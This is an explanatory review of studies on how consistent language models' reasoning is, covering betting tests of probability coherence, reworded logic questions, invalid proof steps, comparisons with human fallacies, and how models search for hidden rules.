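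One possible cause is next-token prediction itself. Imagine a body of text in which half of the writers assert a claim and half deny it. In one style, 70% of the text comes from writers who assert the claim, and in another style, 70% comes from writers who deny it. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is in the first style and 0.3 when it is in the second. Both predictions describe the text correctly, but changing the style doesn't change the facts, and a bettor can buy the claim at 0.3 and sell it at 0.7. Dragonevskiy points out that neither more text of this kind nor a larger model would remove the gap. This explanation fits the results for the mountains and rivers, but nobody has tested it on them.

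### Training a model to avoid losing bets

If a bettor's profit measures incoherence, developers can train a model to reduce that profit. In September 2026, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions while penalising it for the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the best available bets. On new claims and their negations, the median profit fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs also made the model less accurate, and the models from those runs did no better than guessing on questions that required a short chain of reasoning.

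The training produced two useless ways for a model to avoid losing bets. One was to give every claim a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. The other was to give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for assigning probabilities far from the truth to claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the average profit on negation was 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the factual questions alone. Eight of the ten runs met the standard set in advance for a stable result. The new penalty amounts to an answer key for some claims, so consistency without a key was not enough here.

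The penalty for being far from the truth, used alone, cut the profit on negation by more than half but did not reduce the profit from switching formats. Adding the betting penalty cut the profit from switching formats to less than a third of what it had been.

Low betting losses can be misleading even in a model that has had no such training. When Dragonevskiy went back and measured the original four models' confidence, the 7-billion-parameter model was close to certain on almost every kind of question. Some of the questions were about invented things, for which the appropriate probability was usually about 0.5. A model that picks an answer at random, gives it a probability of 1 and gives its negation 0 will never lose to a bettor. The larger models therefore looked more coherent partly because they were more confident. SmolLM3-3B, from a different family, was much more confident about real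 things than invented ones, so its low losses are better evidence of coherence.

Chance can also make a model look consistent. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) that some relations are very easy to satisfy. Random judgments would satisfy "If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal" 75% of the time, because it fails in only one of four cases, when a model accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal". Judging a claim and its negation consistently is harder, because a model must accept exactly one of them, and random judgments would do so half the time. They therefore count a model as consistent on an example only if it does better than chance.

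By this standard, twelve base models were consistent on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples. Larger models did worse on implications like the one about golden retrievers. The smallest Gemma 3 model was consistent on 80% of these examples and the largest tested was consistent on 45%, because the larger models gave more probability to the specific word ("dog") than to the general one ("mammal").

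This last result is weak evidence about what the models would infer. People usually continue "a golden retriever is a" with "dog", even though they know it is also a mammal. Richardson and colleagues adjust the probabilities for the number of plausible continuations, but the adjustment can't fully separate what is true from what people tend to write. They also warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

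### Asking the same question in other words

Rewording a question is a more direct check because it needs no probabilities. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the first question gives the premises that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The second replaces the conditional with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The third asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. The fourth asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the correct answer from yes to no. The fifth changes only the grammar.

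Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers match their answer key. This measures accuracy across rewordings, because five wrong answers that agree with each other would count as inconsistent.

In tests run in April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If the rewordings had been as easy as the originals and the errors independent, the second figure would have been about 95% (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95), so the rewording must have caused most of the failures. The grammatical change did little harm. The model got both the original and that version right in 98.7% of families, compared with 72.4% for the original and the contrapositive.

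Setting GPT-5.4-mini to a high level of reasoning raised its score from 60.3% to 85.4%, while prompting it to think step by step raised it only to 61.7%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 96.9%. The larger GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, got 86.6% of the families right both with and without reasoning, but its scores by category were very different between the two settings.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
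|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both" and "neither") | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Several steps in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors with nested negations such as "it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals". It also helped with fallacies such as affirming the consequent. Performance on "all" and "some" questions collapsed because GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions with reasoning on, compared with 5 without it. Gu and Chen count all of these answers as wrong.

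Some of those answers might be defensible. In traditional logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. If a question depended on this difference, a cautious model could have good reason to disagree with the key.

But the published counts show that GPT-5.4's answers were also inconsistent with each other. It answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 original questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the versions that reworded "all" or "some", and 26 of those that reversed the correct answer. That leaves only 5 such answers for the remaining version, so at most 5 families can have received "cannot be determined" all five times. All 40 families that GPT-5.4 failed contain that answer at least once, so in at least 35 of them it answered yes or no to one version and "cannot be determined" to another.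 If the rewordings are equivalent, those answers can't all be right, whichever logic the answer key is based on.

### Proof steps that a model rejects when asked separately

A model's work on a long task can also contradict its answer to a short question. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to write 300 logical proofs in a very simple notation. Each step draws a conclusion from at most five earlier claims, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows. The notation has few rules, so a failed step is usually an error in logic.

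For each of the nine strongest models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from every proof that contained a logical error and separately asked the same model whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every one of these steps and gave a counterexample each time. GPT-5.2, the most stable of the nine, had written an invalid step in 58 of its 300 proofs (19%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 161 (54%). Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a figure of nearly 40% for GPT-5.2, but they use an index designed to magnify small shares.

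All the steps in this follow-up were invalid, so a model biased towards answering "no" would also have rejected them all. That bias can't fully explain the results, because a model can't produce counterexamples just by saying no. The program served as an answer key for choosing the steps. A tester without one could ask a model about every step it had written, but this would take many more queries.

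The mistakes were elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred "A15" from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro affirmed the consequent, inferring "A4" from "if A4 then A10" and "A10". Gemini rejected the same inference when asked about it separately, so testing that pattern on its own would not have revealed the problem.

Gemini may have misread its premises. The premise listed just before was "if not A4, then not A10", which together with "A10" does imply "A4". This would be a lookup error rather than a bad inference. Misreading is a less convincing explanation for other errors, such as inferring "A10" from "A8 or A10" and "A8". Whatever the cause, a model can reliably recognise an invalid pattern and still use it in the middle of a long proof.

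In a separate task, models had to check finished proofs and describe the first error they found. Some descriptions contradicted the verdict they were meant to support. For example, GPT-4.1 marked a correct proof as wrong, then concluded in its description of the error that there was none. Newer models did this much less often, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a page-long example from Grok 4. Weaker models also tended to write more when they were wrong. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions averaged 424 characters when it rejected a correct proof and 281 when it had found a real error. Length could therefore serve as an easily measured warning sign where no answer key exists, but it would have to be calibrated for each model.

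### Deciding what to correct

When a check turns up a contradiction, the test may be at fault. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first round of measurements because one of the answer options was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. The bets between formats exposed the mistake. Rewordings can also change the meaning slightly. In the grammatical version of the question about rain, Gu and Chen ask whether the ground is "made wet", but it could already be wet for another reason.

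Even if the contradiction is real, it may not be clear which answer to give up. Many of the models that Holliday and colleagues tested inferred from "John might clean his room or go to the lecture" that he might clean his room and he might go to the lecture. They did not infer this from "John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture", yet most models also judged the two premises equivalent. In the standard logic of "might", the premises are equivalent and neither inference is valid. Some linguists accept the first inference and reject the second, as the models did, so they must give up the equivalence. This case has no argument like the Fido one that both sides accept. The same difficulty arises in any test that depends on several assumptions at once.

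Compromising between inconsistent answers doesn't reliably make them more accurate either. Dragonevskiy changed a model's probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them coherent, without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims paired with rewordings. When two answers disagree and one is right, a compromise can move the right one towards the wrong one.

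Errors that a model makes consistently are the hardest to find. The invalid proof steps were easy to expose because the models didn't accept them consistently. Suppose a model always reads "if" as "if and only if". It will accept affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent as readily as modus ponens and modus tollens. All four patterns are valid for "if and only if", so the model's four judgments are consistent, and a check that compared only those answers would find nothing. To expose the habit, a tester has to lead the model to a conclusion that it denies. The earlier argument about Paris would work, because this model would have to conclude that Paris is in Italy.

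## Do theories of human error predict a model's mistakes?

Consistency checks miss errors that a model makes every time. A theory of human error could help find them, because it predicts which problems people will get wrong and which wrong conclusions they will draw. Language models learn from human writing, so the same predictions might hold for them. One theory predicted a fair number of the errors that models made up to early 2025. But newer models differ from people in several ways, and the same error can have different causes.

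### Answering a question too early

The philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues developed the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "about questions"). According to the theory, people treat a premise that leaves several alternatives open as a question and the next premise as its answer. They keep the alternative that best fits the answer and discard the rest, sometimes too early.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, explain the theory with a card puzzle. (This is a different Richardson from the one behind the golden retriever test.) Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an unpublished experiment, 60% of people said yes. The theory explains their answer in four steps:

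1. The first premise raises a question: is this the situation with Mary's ace and someone's king, or the one with John's queen and someone's jack?
2. The reasoner takes "Sally has a king" as the answer. The first alternative mentions a king and the second doesn't.
3. The reasoner keeps the first alternative and discards the second.
4. Mary has an ace in the only alternative left, so the reasoner concludes that she has one.

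The mistake is in step 3. If John has a queen, Mary has a jack and no ace, and Sally has a king, then both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

In simple cases, the theory measures how well an alternative fits a new premise by giving it one point for each of its basic claims that also occurs in the premise. Only the alternatives with the highest score remain. In several experiments, people were told that a hand of cards contains an ace and a queen, or else a king and a jack. On learning that the hand contains an ace, most concluded that it contains a queen. The first alternative scores 1 and the second 0, so only the first remains. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a hand with a king, a jack and an ace would also fit the premises.

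Asking a further question can prevent the error. If the reasoner first asks whether the second kind of hand might also contain an ace, there are three alternatives: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; king and jack without an ace. "There is an ace" now fits the first two equally well, so the reasoner keeps both and no longer concludes that there is a queen. Koralus has proved that conclusions that still follow after every further question of this kind are correct by the usual standards of logic.

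The same procedure also produces good inferences such as modus ponens. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) point out in *Humans in Humans Out* that a language model trained mostly on sound human arguments could still pick up the fallacies, because it would be learning the procedure that produces both.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this idea on 61 problems from a book about the theory. For each problem, they asked the models what, if anything, follows. GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on 11 problems (18%), GPT-3.5 on 20 (33%) and GPT-4 on 21 (34%), so nearly all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

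GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, and errors other than the predicted fallacies nearly disappeared. The published percentages imply that 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers were predicted fallacies, compared with 21 of GPT-4's 22.

The increase depended on how the question was asked. When Koralus and Wang-Maścianica stated the predicted conclusion and asked whether it followed, the three models accepted fallacies on 18%, 23% and 20% of the problems, with no clear trend. People can also respond differently when judging a conclusion than when producing one. All three models are now several generations old.

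### Generating problems that people should get wrong

The set had only 61 problems, and some were versions of famous puzzles that the models had probably seen in training. Richardson and colleagues therefore generated new problems with PyETR, a program that computes the theory's predictions for any set of premises.

The generator starts from a few basic forms, such as modus ponens and the puzzle about the single hand. It changes them at random by adding or negating a claim, adding an alternative, or replacing a name with "some" or "every". It keeps adding premises until the problem has 4 to 11 basic claims and the theory predicts a single definite conclusion that doesn't follow. Richardson and colleagues put 383 such problems into twelve mostly invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models couldn't rely on facts they had learned.

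In one problem, the first premise is that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and the second is that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts. This doesn't follow, because the asteroid might be visible and the moon not. According to the theory, the first premise raises the question of whether the moon is visible, and the second seems to answer it because it mentions a visible moon but not an invisible one.

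The models answered in their own words and were told that there might be no valid conclusion. GPT-4.1-mini translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. One program then checked whether the answer followed from the premises, and another, PyETR, checked whether the theory predicts that people would accept it. An answer that didn't follow but matched the prediction counted as a human-like fallacy. An answer that repeated a premise counted as correct, so a model could be marked correct without inferring anything new. The test compares the models' answers with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems.

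### How much does the correlation show?

The main measure is the share of a model's errors that the theory predicts:

fallacy rate = predicted wrong answers / all wrong answers

Across 38 models, this rate rose with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.360 (p = 0.0265), where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The rate also correlated with estimated training compute (0.489) among the models that had an estimate, so the result doesn't depend only on people's votes. The proportion of correct answers averaged 40.6% and was unrelated to the rating.

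The effect is modest. With a linear correlation of 0.364, the rating accounts for about 13% of the variation between models. The real uncertainty is also probably larger than the p-value suggests, because its calculation treats the 38 models as independent. Many are closely related, such as Claude 2.0 and 2.1 or two versions of GPT-3.5.

Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's rating and how many predicted fallacies it committed, so they went too far when they first described the result as inverse scaling, which means that better models do worse at something. If total errors stay level and the predicted share rises, the number of predicted fallacies should rise too, but the data are evidently too noisy to show it. The version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 has a more cautious title, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns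 in LLM Reasoning*.

The design also made it hard to measure what reasoning models could do. They had at most 2,400 tokens for thinking, and the published example prompts included an instruction to answer immediately. The study excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, because more than 20% of its answers couldn't be translated.

The published statistics contain a hint that reasoning matters. Richardson and colleagues tested whether reversing the premises reduced each model's fallacies. When a model commits few fallacies, the test statistic is roughly

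z ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b),

where a and b are the numbers of fallacies in the original and reversed orders. For the reasoning model o1-mini, half of the fallacies disappeared and z was 0.58. The only whole numbers that fit are a = 2 and b = 1. By the same method, GPT-4.5 committed about 25 predicted fallacies and Mistral Large about 125. If this reconstruction is right, o1-mini had almost stopped making the errors that the study was about.

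### What reversing the premises shows

The theory predicts that the order of the premises matters, because people can't treat a premise as an answer before they have heard the question. Experiments on people confirm this for the puzzle about the single hand. In the models, reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of the predicted fallacies into correct answers, and the reduction was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. A second run in the original order would be a useful comparison, because some of those answers might have changed anyway.

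A bigger difficulty is that the theory doesn't predict an order effect for every problem. If the puzzle about the moon is reversed, the first alternative becomes "asteroid B is visible" and the second "moon 2 is visible". The other premise still mentions the moon and not the asteroid, so the theory predicts that the moon will be chosen again, which is the same fallacy. Yet Richardson and colleagues' example of a successful reversal, from Gemma 2 9B, has this form. Something else must have changed that model's answer. A better test would compare problems where the theory predicts an order effect with problems where it doesn't.

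Premise order also affects models for other reasons. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy fell by more than 30% when premises didn't come in the order a reasoner would use them. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the more specific premise first helped GPT-4o with one pattern but hurt GPT-4 Turbo.

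*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports large order effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in a test of judgments about men and women in different professions, but no significant effect in the human data. An order effect is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons like a person.

### Do the errors of newer models look more human?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 383 problems on 2026 models. The closest study, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), uses a different task. It compares people's errors with those of two open reasoning models on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

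LeGris and colleagues started with a correct program for each puzzle. For every wrong answer, a language model suggested small edits to the program, and they kept only the edits that reproduced that answer exactly. They found such edits for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

The most common error among both humans and models was to perform the right operation with the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were of this kind (43% at low effort and 62% at high). A classifier given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle could tell which was which 68% to 77% of the time for the weaker settings. For the two most accurate settings, it could do so only 57% to 63% of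 the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

These results support the broader idea that the errors stronger models still make are more orderly and look more human. But the results cover only four settings of two models and do not bear on the erotetic theory. Although models can make the same kinds of mistakes as people, the two groups found different puzzles hard. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model settings.

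### The pull of believable conclusions

Content effects are another well-known resemblance between language models and people. People often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, as Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983. For example, "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; so some dogs are pets" sounds valid, but it has the same form as "All dogs are animals; some animals are cats; so some dogs are cats", which is obviously invalid.

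A tester measures the effect by comparing accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) did this for 14 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
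| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

The difference averaged 10.8 points but varied widely between models. The best models had almost no content effect on these short arguments. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since GPT-OSS-20B did far better than Llama 3.3 70B, and training to reason at length didn't remove the effect from Qwen3-Next. Two of the 14 models didn't show the human pattern of doing better when logic and belief agreed.

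Content matters outside formal logic too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with two possible endings. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. 79% of people chose "colder", the answer counted as correct, but fewer than 1% did when the story was about stew instead of coffee.

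The models made many of the same errors as people. Across categories of story, Gemma 4 12B's scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. But the most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models avoided many typical human mistakes.

Some of those mistakes may be sensible readings of the story. A storyteller who mentions stew and then a stove usually means that someone is heating the stew. Agreement between people and models might show that both have learned how stories work. Studdiford and Lupyan prefer to explain the agreement by pattern matching in both, partly because of experiments on the models' internal components.

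### Where models and people differ

The clearest evidence of a difference between people and models comes from everyday inferences that are likely but not certain. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, took 105 questions from an older test of common sense that asks which of two outcomes is more likely, and turned each outcome into a separate inference. For instance, a question about a drought became one inference that the crops perished and another that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each of the 210 conclusions from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

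People and models largely agreed about conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely. They diverged on conclusions in between, because the models rarely gave a rating near the middle of the scale. Unreliable human data didn't cause this divergence. When Kamath and colleagues gave 30 of the items to new participants, the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals. More reasoning effort never changed a model's median rating on those items by a statistically significant amount.

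The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3 varied less on every one of the 210 items. This is weaker evidence than the lack of middling ratings, which doesn't depend on how much any one model varies. One person asked 30 times would presumably also vary less than 30 different people, so Kamath and colleagues told the models to answer as various characters, such as a barista in Ottawa, and also pooled the ratings of all eight models. Neither method produced human-like variation.

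These inferences have no agreed right answer, so a model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong. Other studies find differences between models and people where there is a clear standard. People sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A, which it can't be, and sometimes as more probable than either A or B alone. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 made only the first of these errors. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation nearly always added up to 1, while people's often didn't.

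Results for causal reasoning are similar. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Someone who learns that it rained should think it less likely that the sprinkler was on, but people typically adjust too little. They also tend to treat independent causes as correlated. Most of the models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) adjusted more than people did, and only a minority treated the causes as correlated. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer made the bias errors that earlier studies had reported on classic psychological tests.

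A model may do well on a classic test because it was trained on that test. Most of the models that Kamath and colleagues tested were probably trained on the older common-sense questions too, which could have affected their ratings. But those questions only required choosing the more likely outcome, so there were no ratings from 0 to 100 to memorise. A theory of human error now seems more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting what a current model will do.

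### Can the same error have different causes?

People and a model may reach the same wrong answer in different ways. A task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an error even in people. Four cards show E, C, 4 and 5, and the rule is "If a card has an E on one side, it has a 4 on the other." To test the rule, you must turn over E and 5, but many people choose E and 4.

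In the Wason selection task, people who choose E and 4 to test the rule "If a card has an E, it has a 4" might be looking for cards that confirm the rule, or they might just be picking the cards it mentions. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same question about models. Adding "not" to the rule separates the two explanations. If the rule is "If a card has an E, it does *not* have a 4", someone seeking confirmation will choose E and 5, while someone picking the cards mentioned will still choose E and 4, which is now correct.

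The puzzle about the moon needs a similar test. A model that reasons as the erotetic theory describes will conclude that moon 2 is visible, but so will a model that repeats whichever claim occurs twice. A model may also have learned the error from people's written arguments. Richardson and colleagues accept that their results don't imply shared internal processes, and suggest human reasoning in the training data as one alternative explanation.

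The theory's claim about further questions could help distinguish these explanations. Asking the model whether moon 2 might be invisible while the asteroid is visible should block the fallacy. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found preliminary evidence that prompts of this kind help. But any prompt to think carefully might do the same, so a fair test would compare this question with an equally long prompt that doesn't bring back the discarded alternative. If only the question about moon 2 helped, that would support the theory's account of the error in models, though a model could still have learned the procedure very differently from people.

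People who check a model's work are likely to miss mistakes they would have made themselves, so errors that models share with people matter in practice, whatever their cause.

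## Do models test their own conclusions against evidence?

In Wason's card task, people test a rule they are given. Scientists usually have to find the rule themselves through a form of induction, generalising from a limited number of cases. Such a conclusion can be false even if the reasoner has made no mistake, so a careful reasoner keeps testing it and gives it up if the evidence goes against it. Language models can settle on a rule too readily and can keep it too long.

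### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain the regularity in series such as the random "2, 33, 9, 25, 51". The title refers to Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe", the human failings that he thought included a tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is.

They generated 724 series and showed the models five numbers from each. In 262 of them, the numbers grew by a fixed amount, by a fixed factor, or by steadily increasing steps, as in "4, 7, 11, 16, 22". Another 262 followed the same three patterns, but with one number off by 1. The last 200 were random, and in half of those each number was larger than the one before.

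The request to "explain the regularity" implies that there is one, so Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the answer "random". OpenAI's o3 graded all the answers, and for the random series it could accept either a rule that fitted or a statement that the series was random. The table shows how often each model gave a rule that did not fit.

| Model | Random series | Random series, "random" allowed | Random increasing series | Random increasing series, "random" allowed |
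|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% | 93% | 54% |
| o3 | 48% | 6% | 34% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% | 44% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 69% | 70% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% | 96% | 80% |

All five models explained every series that grew by a fixed amount, so they could recognise a simple rule. Allowing the answer "random" greatly reduced the errors of every model except Gemini, which suggests that many of the errors occurred because the models tended not to reject the question. But series that looked almost regular still caused errors even when "random" was allowed. For example, o4-mini gave wrong explanations for 54% of the series that grew by a fixed factor except for one number.

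A polynomial of degree four or less can pass through any five points, so some rule fits any five numbers. The models' mistake was to state rules that contradicted the numbers they were given. Some of the rules from o3 and o4-mini were based on atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes.

In response to the first prompt, o3 identified 28 of the 100 random series as random and gave rules for the other 72. As the grader, it rejected 48 of those rules. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as wrong. But o3 rejected the rules in a separate conversation, with a prompt that described how the series had been generated. Much like the models that rejected their own invalid proof steps, o3 could detect the errors when asked to check, but this doesn't show that it had noticed them when it first answered.

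### Connections that the evidence doesn't support

A model can also find a pattern where the evidence is only uneven or suggestive, which psychologists call illusory pattern perception. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave three tests of it to nine models and to 100 people per test.

In the first test, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another, then chose a teammate from one of the two communities. Both had the same proportion of good acts, 18 out of 26 and 9 out of 13. The second test had the same design but asked participants to choose between two companies to invest in. In the third, participants read two ambiguous stories and rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". One story involved a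 surge in a coworker's emails and a decision about a promotion.

| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Average of the nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

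Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result for the two choices. This is open to question, because there can be a good reason to prefer the larger group. Suppose we start out with no idea how well either community behaves, and consider every rate of good behaviour equally likely. The probability that the next act will be good is then

(good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2),

which is 19/28 ≈ 0.679 for the larger community and 10/15 ≈ 0.667 for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but someone who has to choose and always takes the better option will choose the larger community every time.

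A further experiment partly answers this objection. Mai and colleagues made the larger community slightly worse, with 16 good acts out of 24, so that the smaller one scored higher on the same formula (0.667 against 0.654). The four models tested still chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time. But a cautious chooser might also prefer the community with the longer record. When the two communities had equal numbers of statements, the models usually preferred the one with the higher proportion of good behaviour.

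The ratings of the stories are more convincing. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when records directly confirmed one. The model clearly responded to evidence, but its average rating for the ambiguous stories (6.24) was much closer to its average for confirmed connections than to "uncertain".

Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the effect but did not remove it. On average, they had chosen the smaller community 31 percentage points less often than people did, and the prompting narrowed this gap to 20 points. They had rated the stories about 24% higher than people did, and this difference fell to 11%.

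Mai and colleagues also changed the internal activity of three small open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as weighing evidence. First they added a reminder to the prompt that discouraged unsupported conclusions, and recorded the ten features that changed most. Then they removed the reminder and made the same changes directly. Llama 8B's average rating of the stories fell from 5.94 to 4.48, and Gemma's from 5.12 to 4.04, while the quality of the answers dropped by about 5%.

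These changes imitate the effect of the reminder, so they show one way to reduce the error but not necessarily what caused it. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison, because almost any change of that size might push a one-sided answer towards the middle.

### Why confirming cases can fail to expose a wrong rule

After coming up with a rule, a reasoner should test it on cases that could show it to be wrong. Wason studied this in 1960 with a game in which players are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule. They try to discover the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one follows it.

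Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the hidden rule is "any three increasing numbers". The player tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 100, 102, 104, and the answer is "yes" each time. Every triple that fits the guess is increasing and so also fits the hidden rule, which means the player can never get a "no" by testing such triples.

To discover the mistake, the player must try a triple that the guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3. The guess predicts "no" but the answer is "yes", so the guess is wrong. Not every such triple reveals the mistake, because the answer may also be "no", as it is for 6, 4, 2.

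If the guess is too broad, though, a case that fits it can refute it. Suppose the player guesses "any three increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "even numbers that go up by two". The player tries 1, 2, 3, expecting a "yes", and gets a "no". The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made this point in 1987. Testing cases that fit the guess is therefore a bad strategy only for some wrong guesses, and a player doesn't know in advance which kind of guess they have made.

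### How models search for a hidden rule

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's game to words, since models have probably seen the original in training. A player might see the items "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all of which are vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". The first guess will usually be too narrow, so the player has to test an item outside that guess, such as an insect. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game.

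GPT-5.2-Chat found the hidden category in 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every model without reasoning training.

The models that relied most on confirming tests generally did worst. Confirming tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of confirming tests and success was −0.78. Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed the 1,200 individual games, allowing for differences between models, and estimated that the odds of success were about a third lower when the share of confirming tests was ten percentage points higher.

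Bertolazzi and colleagues say that searching for disconfirming cases is the primary driver of success. Their evidence is correlational, and the games favour that strategy by design. A stronger test would be to instruct the same model to look for disconfirming cases in some games and not in others. Still, the individual turns support their explanation. For almost every model, the model's current guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, and in those turns only a case outside the guess could expose the error.

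Each model also gave the yes-or-no feedback for its own games, in a separate conversation. Wrong feedback could have misled the players, but in the replies that a human annotator checked, it had no clear effect on success.

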